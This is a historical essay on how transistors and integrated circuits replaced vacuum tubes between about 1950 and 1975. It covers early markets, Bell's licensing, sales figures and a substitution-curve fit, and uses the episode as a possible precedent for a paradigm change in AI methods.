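# The transistor's displacement of vacuum tubes as a precedent for a change of paradigm in AI

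## Tubes, transistors and the question about AI

A transistor amplifies or switches an electric current inside a semiconductor crystal. The physicists John Bardeen and Walter Brattain made the first one in December 1947 at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. For about forty years before that, electronics had depended on the vacuum tube, a sealed bulb in which electrons cross empty space between metal electrodes. Radio, television, radar, long-distance telephony and the first electronic computers used tubes. Between about 1950 and 1975 the transistor took over most of that work, beginning with hearing aids and military equipment.

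The vacuum tube was a mature and successful technology, and the transistor that replaced it did the same job using a different physical principle. Whether the methods behind present AI could be replaced in a similar way depends partly on exactly what the transistor replaced.

### How a tube amplifies and switches

The simplest tube that can amplify is the triode, which has three electrodes. A filament heats the first, the cathode, until electrons escape from its surface into the vacuum. The anode, at the far side, carries a positive voltage and attracts them. Current can flow in only one direction because the anode emits no electrons. A tube with just these two electrodes works as a one-way valve, and "valve" is still the British word for a tube.

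Lee de Forest, an American inventor, added the third electrode, the grid, in 1906 or 1907 (accounts differ). The grid is a sparse mesh between the cathode and anode. Electrons can pass through its gaps, but a negative voltage on the grid turns some of them back. The more negative the grid, the smaller the current that reaches the anode. Almost no current flows into the grid, so controlling the tube takes very little power, yet changing the grid voltage by a few volts can change the output by hundreds of volts.

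This effect lets the tube both amplify and switch. If a weak radio signal drives the grid, the current at the anode follows its ups and downs on a larger scale, which amplifies the signal. If the grid goes negative enough to stop the current, the tube is off, and raising the grid voltage turns it on again. A digital computer needs this switching, with on and off standing for 1 and 0. History of Computer Communications' *The Transistor* defines the transistor by the same two tasks.

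### What limited the tube

Most of the tube's faults follow from the hot cathode. The heater draws power all the time, even when the signal is a millionth of a watt. A vacuum carries away no heat by convection, so the anode of an ordinary tube has to radiate it through the glass. Filaments burn out and cathode coatings wear away. Manufacturers put pins on the base of each tube so that a repairman could pull out a dead one and plug in another.

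Tube equipment could be made smaller than one might expect. Invention & Technology's *Sic Transit Transistor* describes how engineers in the Second World War fitted a small radar set, including its tubes, into the head of a five-inch artillery shell. The Army's hand-held radios were small too, but soldiers had to carry heavy batteries that ran down quickly, and the sets broke down in extreme heat and cold.

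The owner of a household radio could live with all this because the set used only a handful of receiving tubes, the small mass-produced kind. It was a much bigger problem in machines with thousands of tubes. The standard example is ENIAC, which Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, describes as the first electronic digital computer, a machine that US Army Ordnance developed to calculate firing tables for artillery. It held 17,468 tubes and drew 174 kilowatts, according to both Invention & Technology and heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! The ENIAC Six*. The National Museum of the United States Army gives the same number of tubes but puts the power at 150 kilowatts. An itemised breakdown of the lower figure attributes 80 kilowatts to heating the tubes and another 20 to the blower that ventilated them. Heating alone therefore took about 4.6 watts per tube.

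Tubes also burned out. In ENIAC's early days, several failed almost every day, and the machine was idle about half the time. The loss rate later fell to one tube every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum's *ENIAC tube change*, and the maintenance team learned to fix a fault in 15 minutes. Even at one failure a day, any given tube had only about a 1 in 17,000 chance of failing that day, so individual tubes were fairly reliable. Failures were frequent because the machine had so many tubes. Better tubes could only postpone the problem, since designers wanted larger machines.

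Mervin Kelly, Bell's vice-president for research, had run into the same problem. He wanted to replace the mechanical switches in the telephone network with electronic ones, but that meant huge banks of hot tubes, each liable to break down after a few months of constant use. He had in mind a solid-state switch that would need no power most of the time. In the summer of 1945 Bell Labs set up a solid-state physics group under William Shockley, with a semiconductor amplifier as its main goal.

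### The same job in a crystal

A semiconductor conducts electricity better than glass but less well than a metal. Germanium and silicon are the two that matter here. Traces of some impurities give the crystal extra free electrons, making it n-type. Others leave it short of electrons, making it p-type, and the vacancies, called holes, behave like mobile positive charges.

The junction transistor is the easiest type to understand. In its common form, a very thin p-type layer, the base, sits between two n-type regions, the emitter and the collector. When no voltage is applied to the base, a barrier at the boundary between emitter and base holds back the emitter's electrons. A small voltage on the base lowers the barrier, and electrons flow in. Because the base is so thin, most of them reach the collector before they meet a hole. A few do meet holes and fill them, and a small current into the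 base replaces those holes. A small base current therefore controls a much larger current between emitter and collector.

The transistor's emitter corresponds roughly to the triode's cathode, its base to the grid, and its collector to the anode. It has no vacuum and no heater. But the base of a junction transistor draws some current, while a grid draws almost none, and transistors usually work at much lower voltages, so designers could not simply replace the tubes in an existing circuit with transistors. Complex circuits needed reworking, and Invention & Technology reports that many designers found the effort hardly worthwhile.

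Bardeen and Brattain's transistor was a different and more awkward type, the point-contact transistor, in which two fine metal contacts press against a piece of germanium. It depended on effects at the crystal's surface, which nobody could control well. It was noisy, easy to overload and easy to damage, and at first only about 20 percent of those made worked at all. Engineers spoke of a "friendly" effect, in which the trace on a testing oscilloscope moved when someone waved a hand at the transistor. When Bell Labs showed the device to the public in June 1948, its metal case was not much smaller than some existing miniature tubes. The few people it impressed were struck by its low power consumption.

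Shockley worked out the principle of the junction transistor within weeks of the first demonstration, but making one took much longer because it needed a very pure crystal with its layers in the right places. Gordon Teal and Morgan Sparks at Bell Labs had a working one in April 1950, and the laboratory announced it in July 1951. It was far more predictable than the point-contact type because its action takes place inside the crystal and at the junctions between layers. It also used even less power and produced as little noise as the best tubes.

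The first junction transistors were still made of germanium. Germanium melts at a lower temperature than silicon and was easier for early laboratories to purify, but germanium transistors leak current as they warm up. Silicon transistors tolerate more heat. Morris Tanenbaum made a working one at Bell Labs in January 1954, and Texas Instruments announced a commercial version that May. Silicon's second advantage was mainly in manufacturing. In 1955 Carl Frosch and Lincoln Derick, also at Bell Labs, accidentally grew a layer of silicon dioxide on a wafer. They then showed that the oxide protects the surface and keeps impurities out of the silicon beneath it.

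### The planar process and the integrated circuit

Former employees of Shockley founded Fairchild Semiconductor in California in 1957, and the firm built its manufacturing on that oxide. In the planar process, which Jean Hoerni devised there in the late 1950s, workers cover a thin, flat slice of silicon with oxide. They then open small windows in the oxide and let impurities diffuse through them, so each region of the transistor forms where a window was. One sequence of operations makes a whole batch of small, flat transistors.

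Up to this point the transistor was a discrete component. Factories made transistors singly or in batches and sold them as separate parts for someone else to wire together, just as with tubes. Transistors had dealt with the heat and the burn-outs, but somebody still had to connect and test all the parts. ENIAC had around 5 million hand-soldered joints, by the Army museum's count, and by the late 1950s large computers had as many as 200,000 separate components. Engineers called this problem the "tyranny of numbers".

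Robert Noyce, who led Fairchild, saw that the planar process offered a solution. A manufacturer could leave the transistors side by side on the wafer and form the rest of the circuit on the same silicon, by the same kind of steps, to make an integrated circuit. Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments had built one on a piece of germanium in the summer of 1958, but had put its parts together by hand. Noyce's version, which he described in early 1959, suited mass production. Epicoco (2013), in *Knowledge patterns and sources of leadership*, traces the growth that followed: a few scores of transistors on a chip in the early 1960s, a few hundred by the end of the decade, and thousands in the first microprocessors, which put a computer's whole processor on one chip.

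Invention & Technology calls the discrete transistor "the final stage in an older technical tradition", that of building circuits from individual parts. On that reading, the tube era ended in two steps. Transistors replaced tubes as components, and integrated circuits later replaced the assembly of individual components. The second step had larger consequences, and nobody in 1948 could have described it.

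| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1947 | Bardeen and Brattain demonstrate the point-contact transistor |
| 1951 | Bell Labs announces the junction transistor |
| 1952 | Bell Labs licenses the technology to other firms; the first hearing aid with a transistor appears |
| 1954 | Texas Instruments announces a commercial silicon transistor; the first all-transistor radio goes on sale |
| 1958–1959 | Fairchild develops the planar process; Kilby and Noyce devise integrated circuits; the first commercial transistor computers arrive |
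| 1962 | Integrated circuits come to market |
| 1971 | Intel introduces its microprocessor |
| Mid-1970s | Transistors and integrated circuits do most of the work that receiving tubes did in 1950 |

Sources disagree about the computers. Invention & Technology reports that IBM marketed its first transistor machine, the 7090, in 1955. That looks like an error, since History of Computer Communications reports that IBM announced its transistorized 7070 in September 1958 and lists General Electric's 210, of June 1959, as the first transistor computer that customers could buy. The last row also needs a qualification, because some tubes remained in use long after the 1970s, including the television picture tube and the magnetron in microwave ovens.

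### Paradigms and levels

Besides the tubes themselves, tube engineers had design rules, published curves for each type, a sense of which improvements were worth pursuing, and years of practice. In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi proposed the term "technological paradigm" for this combination in "Technological paradigms and technological trajectories", published in the journal *Research Policy*. The paper had been cited 10,789 times by March 2021, according to Academia Europaea's *Giovanni Dosi*. Dosi adapted the word from Thomas Kuhn, who had used "paradigm" for the shared outlook of a scientific field. A technological paradigm is a shared way of solving a class of technical problems. It consists of the devices or methods, the knowledge behind them and the skills for building with them.

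Semiconductors were a main case for the idea from the start, and Dosi's book *Technical Change and Industrial Transformation* (1984) applied the theory to the industry. Epicoco reads the two works as showing that semiconductors emerged from radically new knowledge, which researchers developed around the need to make components smaller. This emphasis on size fits the later history better than the beginning. Kelly complained about reliability and power as much as bulk, and the first transistor saved little space.

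Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, include in a paradigm the tacit knowledge that people and organisations have in practice but cannot fully write down, along with shared ideas of how to improve things and a basic template for the product. A paradigm also determines how engineers measure progress. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, illustrate this with the tube. Tube designers worked on heat loss, the vacuum, miniaturisation and reliability. With solid-state components, heat loss mattered less and miniaturisation mattered far more. Dosi and Nelson call such a steady direction of improvement a trajectory, and a change of paradigm usually changes it.

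Their definition differs from ordinary usage because they call progress along an existing trajectory "normal", however large or fast it is, and reserve "radical" for innovations that come with a new paradigm. A tube ten times as reliable as its predecessor would therefore have been normal progress, while the transistor of 1948 was radical even though it was noisy and fragile.

It also matters where in a product the change happens. Dosi and Nelson distinguish a product's components from its architecture, the way the components fit together. Electronics has three such levels. The device is the tube or the transistor. The circuit is the arrangement of devices and other parts that does something useful, such as amplifying a radio signal. The system is the complete radio, computer or telephone exchange. The phrase "the technology changed" could refer to any of the three. A replacement at one level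 can leave the level above it much as it was. For example, a transistor radio received the same stations as a tube radio, even though the device was new and the circuit had to be redesigned.

### The question about AI

AI also has levels, and four useful ones are the hardware, the architecture, the learning method and the whole system. Most of today's leading AI systems use the same learning method, deep learning, and most of the language models among them use the same architecture, the transformer.

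Deep learning means training many-layered neural networks by gradient descent on large amounts of data. Each layer of a neural network performs simple calculations on the output of the layer before it, and adjustable numbers called weights determine what the calculations produce. The weights start out more or less random. The training program runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. This is one step of gradient descent, and training repeats it many times.

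The transformer is a design for such a network that researchers at Google published in 2017. In its central operation, called attention, the network calculates how relevant the other pieces of a text are to each word or piece of a word, and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance. Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers trained by deep learning. Since the transformer is an architecture and deep learning is a learning method, another architecture could replace the transformer without replacing deep learning.

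People who work on AI disagree about whether the most capable future systems will use today's architecture or learning method. Some expect larger and better versions of current systems. Others expect a new architecture with the same kind of training, and others think the learning method will have to be replaced.

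## The first uses: hearing aids, weapons and portable radios

When the transistor went on sale, it did most of the tube's jobs worse and cost far more. Mail-order catalogues listed it at $18 in July 1952, according to Radio-Electronics' *Transistor Production at All-Time High Level* (1952). Six American companies were then making nearly 8,500 a month, and 6,000 of those went to the military. A single order for 2,000 transistors would have taken most of a month's remaining supply.

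Nearly all of these were point-contact transistors, which were noisy and fragile. Only Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm, reported making junction transistors, and it made fewer than 100 a month. When Bell's scientists first grew them from molten germanium, about one in twenty worked, according to Invention & Technology's *The Revolution In Your Pocket*.

Transistors also performed poorly at high frequencies. Dukat (1956) explains why in *The Transistor in Industry*. In a tube, an electric field pulls the electrons across the gap. In the transistors of the early 1950s, charge diffused randomly across the base, which took longer, so the device amplified fast signals weakly. A thinner base reduced the delay but was hard to make.

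Few engineers felt a pressing need for the transistor. Ian Ross, later president of Bell Labs, recalls that tubes in 1947 seemed to meet every conceivable need. Pat Haggerty, who took Texas Instruments into the transistor business, said in 1980 that the device's importance had been not at all obvious between 1948 and 1950 (Burgess, 2011). Radio-Electronics concluded that an $18 transistor was practical only where extreme miniaturisation or some other special need ruled out the tube.

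### Hearing aids

Hearing-aid wearers had such a need, mainly because of batteries. A portable tube set usually needed a low-voltage battery to heat the filaments and a high-voltage one for the anodes. The batteries were at least as large as the rest of the hearing aid and weighed up to 2.5 pounds, according to Becker Medical Library's *Concealed Hearing Devices of the 20th Century*. Wearers strapped them under their clothes. The tubes had become very small, but by 1950 the batteries kept manufacturers from shrinking the hearing aid further, according to Hearing Aid Museum's *Body-Style Transistor Hearing Aids*.

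The historian Mara Mills (2011), in *Hearing Aids and the History of Electronics Miniaturization*, traces how the transistor reached hearing-aid makers. Norman Krim of Raytheon had developed very small tubes for hearing aids in the late 1930s, and the firm came to supply 95 percent of hearing-aid manufacturers. In 1948 Raytheon opened a production line for point-contact transistors, but the hearing-aid companies sent most of them back because a slight knock could ruin them. After Raytheon's engineers learned to make junction transistors, Krim toured the dozen or so largest hearing-aid companies and returned in two weeks with $3 million in orders. Mills dates the engineers' success to 1951, but *Radio-Electronics* found no junction transistors in production at Raytheon in the spring of 1952, so volume production must have started later.

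The Sonotone 1010 hearing aid, which appeared in December 1952, was the first commercial product to contain a transistor, according to the Computer History Museum's *Amplifying History*. Its two miniature tubes handled the faint signal from the microphone, and its single transistor drove the earphone. Using the transistor only at the end kept its noise out of the early stages, where later stages would have amplified it along with the speech. The hearing aid was no smaller than earlier ones, so the only benefit to buyers was that they spent less on batteries.

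That saving was enough. Invention & Technology reports that a transistor cost about five times as much as a comparable tube, and that a wearer saved the difference on batteries in about a year. Dukat gives the price of a hearing-aid transistor in 1953 as over $8, which allows a rough calculation:

- If the transistor cost $8, the comparable tube cost about $1.60, and each substitution added $6.40.
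- An instrument with three transistors therefore cost about $19 more to build than one with three tubes.
- To recover $19 in a year, the wearer had to save about $1.60 a month on batteries.

At the higher prices that Mills reports, $10 to $16 per transistor, the extra cost would have been $24 to $38, and the wearer would have had to save $2 to $3.20 a month to recover it within a year. Either way, the wearer had a net saving from the second year on, if the transistors lasted.

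The extra cost was also a small part of a hearing aid's price. Most portable hearing aids sold for more than $200 in the late 1930s, when a portable radio could cost as little as $25, according to Distillations' *Sound Waves*. An extra $19 would have added less than a tenth to the price of such a hearing aid and about three-quarters to the price of such a radio, though the comparison is loose because the hearing aid and radio prices are pre-war.

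All-transistor hearing aids followed within weeks. The Hearing Aid Museum's *Maico Model O "Transist-Ear" Transistor (Body) Hearing Aid* dates the first to early January 1953. It had three transistors and weighed 3.1 ounces without its battery. Invention & Technology reports that three-quarters of all hearing aids contained transistors in 1953, and that 97 percent used only transistors in 1954. Sales of hearing aids rose from 225,000 to 335,000 in a single year. A few hybrids remained, such as the Telex 954 of December 1954, which had two tubes and one transistor.

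The transistors in these hearing aids were unreliable. In April 1953 Zenith, a large radio and hearing-aid manufacturer, found that humidity from the wearer's body was making them fail within weeks. Three years later Dukat, a product manager at Raytheon, wrote that many early transistors in plastic cases were still working in hearing aids, though he conceded that the cases did not withstand heat and moisture well. Raytheon had made the transistors that failed in Zenith's hearing aids, so he had reason to emphasize the ones that lasted. The two accounts could both be true if the failures occurred mostly among people who perspired more or lived in damper places, but neither gives a failure rate.

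Hearing-aid wearers had accepted poor amplifiers for the sake of convenience even before transistors arrived. Tube hearing aids of the 1930s sounded much better than the older carbon-granule models, but AT&T's engineers predicted in 1939 that the carbon models would continue to outsell them because they were smaller. Many wearers cared most about keeping the device unnoticed. Speech was also relatively easy to amplify, because its frequencies are low enough for even the early transistors to handle.

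Hearing aids lost far more volume and weight between 1938 and 1945, when they used tubes, than in the next eight years, according to the historians Ernest Braun and Stuart Macdonald, whom Mills quotes. By their account, the transistor let manufacturers continue a trend that was already well under way. Invention & Technology, however, describes hearing aids as shrinking radically once manufacturers redesigned them around the transistor.

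### Weapons

The hearing-aid business was too small to support an industry. Even with three transistors each, those 335,000 instruments would have used about a million a year. The armed forces were a much larger customer and had started earlier. Military interest in miniature electronics began with the walkie-talkie in the late 1930s, according to a 1985 study by the historian Thomas Misa, cited by Mills. The Army Signal Corps was making small numbers of transistors itself by 1949. By 1953 the services were paying for half of Bell's transistor research and underwriting the cost of factories.

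The military wanted transistors for equipment that had to be light and work in harsh conditions, such as missiles, aircraft and field radios. Langlois and Steinmueller point out in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* that performance often matters more than cost in military systems. Between 1955 and 1959, military buyers paid about four times as much per transistor as civilian buyers did.

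Part of that premium paid for silicon. Germanium transistors were adequate for consumer goods, but a missile or an aircraft could get too hot for them. Dukat put the practical limit at about 150°F for germanium and 275°F for silicon. In 1956 he doubted that silicon would see much use in entertainment equipment, because purifying it was so expensive. In 1957 an average silicon transistor cost $17.81 and an average germanium one $1.85, and American manufacturers sold about one million silicon transistors and 28 million germanium ones. By 1965, after years in which almost nobody but the military would buy silicon transistors, they cost 86 cents, against 50 cents for germanium.

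History of Computer Communications gives the government's purchases year by year:

| Year | Government share | Shipments to the federal government ($ million) | Total US semiconductor shipments ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 38% | 15 | 40 |
| 1956 | 36% | 32 | 90 |
| 1957 | 36% | 54 | 151 |
| 1958 | 39% | 81 | 210 |
| 1959 | 45% | 180 | 396 |
| 1960 | 48% | 258 | 542 |

These figures measure spending on all semiconductor devices. The government's share was much higher for transistors alone. If the government paid four times the usual price for all its semiconductors, its 39 percent of spending in 1958 would have bought only about 14 percent of the devices. It therefore accounted for a smaller share of the devices sold than of the manufacturers' income. Its share of spending rose after 1958 partly because the Air Force decided that year to use semiconductors in its Minuteman missile.

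The government also paid for research and for better production lines, including $14 million in 1956 to improve transistor manufacture at twelve firms. Langlois and Steinmueller judge that this money mattered less than the government's purchases. The government spent $5 million on silicon transistor research, but Texas Instruments succeeded with its own money. Fairchild's planar process, also developed privately, then made obsolete most of the production lines that the military had helped to fund. Both firms had military customers in mind, however, so the prospect of sales encouraged advances that the government's research funding had not produced.

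### How Bell let other firms in

Texas Instruments could make transistors because AT&T, which held the patents, licensed them to almost anyone. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes how the licensing worked. Bell held a first meeting in September 1951 for people working on military applications. In April 1952, more than 100 representatives of almost 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium, where Bell's staff taught them how the transistor worked and how to make one. A licence required a $25,000 advance on royalties, which were 5 percent of the transistor's selling price until Bell cut them to 2 percent in 1953. Hearing-aid manufacturers paid no royalties, in homage to Alexander Graham Bell's work for deaf people. More than 30 companies took a licence after the symposium.

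AT&T had several motives for licensing the transistor. The Justice Department had sued in 1949 to break the company up, and AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices for a major invention. They also expected AT&T, which was mainly a telephone company, to benefit from better, cheaper transistors whoever developed them. Jack Morton of Bell Labs argued for licensing because Bell could learn from the other firms. One AT&T vice-president compared licensing to casting bread on the water, and added that "sometimes it comes back angel food cake". The company also worried that the transistor would be classified, which is partly why Bell had hurried to announce it in 1948 and told the military only a week beforehand.

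The licences did bring more inventors into the field. Nagler and colleagues measured this by counting how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents, compared with other companies' patents from the same year and technical class that had the same number of citations before 1952. Until the symposium, other inventors cited the two groups at similar rates. Afterwards, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 135 percent of the comparison group's average, and young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. Citations did not jump again when a court settlement ended the royalties in 1956, which suggests that access to the patents mattered more than the exact price.

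The researchers acknowledge that no other patent of the time was much like the transistor's, which weakens the comparison. They also cannot tell whether the licences produced additional inventions or only sped up ones that would have come anyway, and they cannot fully separate the effect of the licences from that of the teaching. People who attended the symposia responded especially strongly, but most of the additional patents came from inventors who were not there.

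Jack Kilby, who later built the first integrated circuit, also attended. He worked at the time for Centralab, which made circuits for hearing aids. In 1953, the humidity failures at Zenith led him to look for ways to seal transistors inside a circuit. Braun and Macdonald credit his hearing-aid work with teaching him the value of integration.

### Portable radios

The first two successful pocket radios also came from licensees. Haggerty wanted a consumer product that would sell in large numbers, because he expected the cost of a transistor to fall quickly with practice. In the spring of 1954 he committed $2 million, about a twelfth of Texas Instruments' annual revenue, to a portable radio that would sell for around $50. His marketing manager approached every major American radio manufacturer, but none was interested. Industrial Development Engineering Associates agreed to make the radio. It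 was a small Indianapolis company that mostly made antenna boosters for televisions, and it released the radio that autumn under its Regency brand as the TR-1.

The engineers designed the radio around the cost of transistors. Their first working model had eight, and Texas Instruments reduced that to six. Richard Koch at Regency replaced one with a diode, which was simpler and cheaper, and accepted slightly less amplification. He then found a way to use one transistor instead of two at the stage that tunes in the station, which eliminated the one that was hardest to make and left four in total. Less than 10 percent of the transistors Texas Instruments was making were good enough, so workers tested each one and put together sets of four whose combined amplification was sufficient.

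Texas Instruments charged Regency $10 for a set of four transistors, or $2.50 each. The average factory price in 1954 was about $3.90, according to the sales figures that Dukat reproduces. Invention & Technology reports that transistors then cost $10 to $15 each, which would make the discount at least 75 percent, but that range probably refers to small orders or to the scarce types that worked at radio frequencies. Haggerty had based Regency's price on what a transistor would cost once the factory was running at full volume.

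The TR-1 sold for $49.95, much more than a portable radio with tubes. With only four transistors, it did not sound good, and most reviewers criticized it. Some of its capacitors dried out and failed within six months, and its small battery was expensive to run. But it measured three by five by one and a quarter inches and fit in a large shirt pocket. Regency sold at least 100,000, against a forecast of 20 million over three years. Texas Instruments broke even. Haggerty later said that customers would have paid $60 or $65 just as readily, and that the low price had been a strategic mistake because it left no money for further products.

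Raytheon showed in 1955 that a portable transistor radio, like a transistor hearing aid, could recover its higher price through savings on batteries. Its 8-TP-1 was larger than the TR-1, with eight transistors and a bigger loudspeaker, and cost $30 more than a comparable tube portable. In about 360 hours it used 60 cents' worth of batteries, while the tube set used $38 worth. The owner therefore recovered the extra $30 after about 290 hours, or less than ten months at an hour a day. The TR-1 saved much less, because its batteries cost about 40 times as much per hour as the Raytheon's, so its buyers were paying mainly for size and novelty.

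Sony's TR-63 turned the pocket radio into a mass product. Masaru Ibuka had licensed the transistor in 1953, when the Japanese company was young and struggling to stay in business. The TR-63 reached the United States in December 1957 at $39.95. It was slightly smaller than the TR-1 and ran on a new type of nine-volt battery that later became standard. Like the TR-1, it had room only for a small loudspeaker, so its sound was less full than a table radio's, but it let teenagers listen to rock and roll away from the family set. Nagler and colleagues put its sales at more than 1.5 million, and other counts reach seven million by the mid-1960s.

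### Car radios and a rule from 1952

In each of these cases, the customer wanted something that tubes could not provide and could put up with the transistor's faults. Radio-Electronics published much the same rule, that some special need had to exclude the tube, five months before the Sonotone appeared, and the rule correctly predicted the hearing aid. The timing matters because any early buyer must have had some reason to buy, which makes such a rule easy to invent afterwards.

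The military fits this pattern only partly. Its buyers tolerated the price but not a component that failed in a hot missile, so they paid to have the faults removed. Telephone exchanges fit it differently. Mervin Kelly had wanted a solid-state switch for them from the start, and few customers had a stronger need for low power and long life. Yet in 1956, more than eight years after the first transistor, Dukat still described the fully electronic switchboard as something transistors made feasible. An exchange needed thousands of dependable switches at once, whereas a hearing aid needed only three amplifiers and its owner could take it back to the shop if one failed.

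The car radio fits the rule least well. Car radios began to use transistors well before transistors were as cheap as tubes, although drivers did not care how much power a radio drew from the car's battery or how large it was behind the dashboard. By the reasoning of 1952, car radios should have kept using tubes until prices were equal. Dukat made the same argument about television sets, and very few of those contained transistors even in 1963. In car radios, however, transistors solved a problem for the designers. Tubes normally needed a much higher voltage than a car battery supplied, so a car radio contained a vibrator, a mechanical device that helped to step up the voltage and often broke down. Designers got rid of it by using a transistor for the powerful output stage and special tubes that ran on 12 volts for everything else. This hybrid saved space and current and barely changed the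 price.

The Sonotone had also been a hybrid. In both products the designers used a single transistor where it helped most and kept tubes for the rest, so the rule applies to one stage of a circuit as well as to a whole product. The rule describes the first uses better than the largest ones. By 1963 a germanium transistor cost 69 cents on average. Manufacturers put $20.6 million worth of transistors into car radios that year and $12.6 million worth into portables, but only $7.3 million worth into hearing aids and electronic organs combined. Plug-in home radios still used tubes.

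## Two decades of coexistence, in figures

Hearing-aid makers switched to transistors in about two years, but the American electronics industry as a whole took about twenty. Sales of receiving tubes by U.S. factories kept growing at first, from 383 million in 1950 to 480 million in 1955.

The Electronic Industries Association (EIA), the manufacturers' trade group, counted sales of both tubes and transistors. The Radio Annual (1964), a broadcasting yearbook, printed the tube figures through 1962, and Langlois and Steinmueller reproduce the transistor figures for 1957 to 1965. The United States Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971), an inquiry into RCA's closure of a tube plant in Cincinnati, extends both counts to 1970.

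| Year | Tubes sold (million) | For new equipment | For repairs | Value of tubes ($ million) | Transistors sold (million) | Average germanium price | Average silicon price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 383.0 | 301.5 | 69.3 | 250 | – | – | – |
| 1955 | 479.8 | 288.8 | 150.7 | 358 | – | – | – |
| 1957 | 456.4 | 240.7 | 184.5 | 384 | 28.7 | $1.85 | $17.81 |
| 1958 | 397.4 | 191.8 | 167.8 | 342 | 47.1 | $1.79 | $15.57 |
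| 1959 | 432.9 | 227.7 | 170.7 | 369 | 82.3 | $1.96 | $14.53 |
| 1960 | 393.1 | 200.4 | 161.1 | 332 | 127.9 | $1.70 | $11.27 |
| 1961 | 375.0 | 188.2 | 150.2 | 311 | 190.9 | $1.14 | $7.48 |
| 1962 | 361.2 | 190.1 | 134.4 | 302 | 240.3 | $0.82 | $4.39 |
| 1963 | about 329 | – | – | about 270 | 300.0 | $0.69 | $2.65 |
| 1964 | – | – | – | – | 406.9 | $0.57 | $1.46 |
| 1965 | – | – | – | – | 608.1 | $0.50 | $0.86 |
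| 1966 | 361.3 | – | – | 444* | 705.6 | – | – |
| 1968 | 254.2 | – | – | 262* | 545.6 | – | – |
| 1970 | 184.7 | – | – | 166* | 311.8 | – | – |

*Different price basis from the earlier years. Exports and direct government purchases make up the rest of the tube totals.

The 1963 tube figures are estimates. Television Digest (1963), a trade newsletter, reported that the EIA counted 220.4 million tubes worth $181.6 million from January to August. The number of tubes was 9 percent lower than in the same months of 1962, and their value was 11 percent lower. The estimates assume that both fell by the same percentages in the rest of the year.

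Transistor revenue overtook tube revenue in 1963, if the estimate for that year is about right, and unit sales probably followed in 1964. Multiplying units by average prices gives about $69 million for transistors in 1957, against $384 million for tubes. By 1960 the two were close, at $302 million and $332 million. Transistor prices then fell so fast that revenue stayed flat for two years while unit sales nearly doubled. The average price of a transistor fell to that of a tube in about 1964, at a little over 80 cents.

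People in the industry could forecast sales a year ahead fairly accurately. Television Digest (1960) published a forecast that semiconductor sales would grow 37 percent that year, which they did. In early 1963 L. Berkeley Davis of General Electric expected the industry to sell between 280 and 310 million transistors, according to Electronics World's *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* (1963), and it sold 300 million. The magazine's editor added that forecasters had dismissed the receiving tube many times, yet it remained a major part of the components business. Fifteen years after the transistor's invention, tubes still earned their makers about $300 million a year.

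### Repairs and the peak year

Tube makers had two main groups of customers. Manufacturers of radios, televisions and other equipment bought tubes for new products (initial-equipment sales), and repairmen and shops bought them to fix old ones (replacement sales). Between 1950 and 1957, initial-equipment sales fell by a fifth, from 301 million tubes to 241 million. Replacement sales rose from 69 million to 184 million, and total sales rose by 19 percent.

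The growth in repairs came from sets that people already owned. According to the Radio Annual, the United States had 10.6 million televisions in 1950 and 46.7 million in 1957, and every one contained tubes that would eventually fail. A tube maker who looked only at total sales would have seen a healthy business.

But the transistor cannot have caused much of that early fall. Tube sales to equipment makers were 61 million lower in 1957 than in 1950, but the industry sold fewer than 29 million transistors that year, and some of those went into missiles and other uses that had never needed many tubes. Tube sales to equipment makers had also fluctuated for years, from 248 million in 1951 to 294 million in 1953 and back to 247 million in 1954, probably with the output of television sets.

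The comparison from 1955 is more informative because transistor production was growing quickly by then. Over the next two years, tube makers' sales for new equipment fell by 48 million, while replacement sales rose by 34 million, offsetting about 70 percent of the loss. Replacement sales then fell 27 percent between 1957 and 1962, even though the number of televisions rose to 60.8 million. Longer-lasting tubes could explain this decline, as could cheap imports, which are not included in American manufacturers' sales and reached 82 million tubes in 1966.

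The number of tubes peaked in 1955. Their dollar value peaked in 1957, at $384 million, in the EIA's series. The Tariff Commission gives a higher figure, $444 million for 1966, but it took only the number of tubes from the EIA and multiplied it by average prices derived from Commerce Department estimates. Its average for 1966 was $1.23 per tube, while the EIA's figures for early 1963 work out at 82 cents. At 82 cents, the 361 million tubes of 1966 would have been worth about $298 million. Tubes for colour television may have cost more, so part of the increase could be real, but a 50% rise in three years is hard to believe. The commission's average then drops to $1.07 in 1967 and 90 cents in 1970.

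### A substitution curve

Economists and engineers often describe a replacement like this one with an S-shaped curve. *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971) gives the standard version and reports that one simple formula fitted a wide variety of past substitutions remarkably well.

Let *f* be the newcomer's share of combined sales. The model assumes that the share grows at a rate proportional to *f* × (1 − *f*). Growth is slow at first because few people use the new device, fastest when the two are level, and slow again at the end because few users of the old device remain. The solution of that equation is

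ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)) = *a* + *bt*

where *t* is time in years, *a* sets the starting point and *b* sets the speed. The quantity *f* / (1 − *f*) is simply the number of transistors sold for each tube. If the model holds, the logarithm of that ratio rises in a straight line, and two years' figures are enough to draw it.

- In 1957 the ratio was 28.7 / 456.4, or 0.063, and its logarithm was −2.77.
- In 1962 the ratio was 240.3 / 361.2, or 0.665, and its logarithm was −0.41.
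- The logarithm therefore rose by 2.36 in five years, which makes *b* about 0.47 a year.
- Going from a 10 percent share to a 90 percent share means going from a ratio of 1/9 to a ratio of 9, an 81-fold increase. The logarithm of 81 is 4.39, and 4.39 / 0.47 is a little over nine years.

On this line transistors would have reached 10 percent of combined sales in 1958 and 90 percent in 1967.

| Year | Transistor share on the fitted line | Actual share of US makers' sales |
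|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 6% | 6% |
| 1959 | 14% | 16% |
| 1961 | 29% | 34% |
| 1962 | 40% | 40% |
| 1963 | 52% | about 48% |
| 1966 | 81% | 66% |
| 1970 | 97% | 63% |

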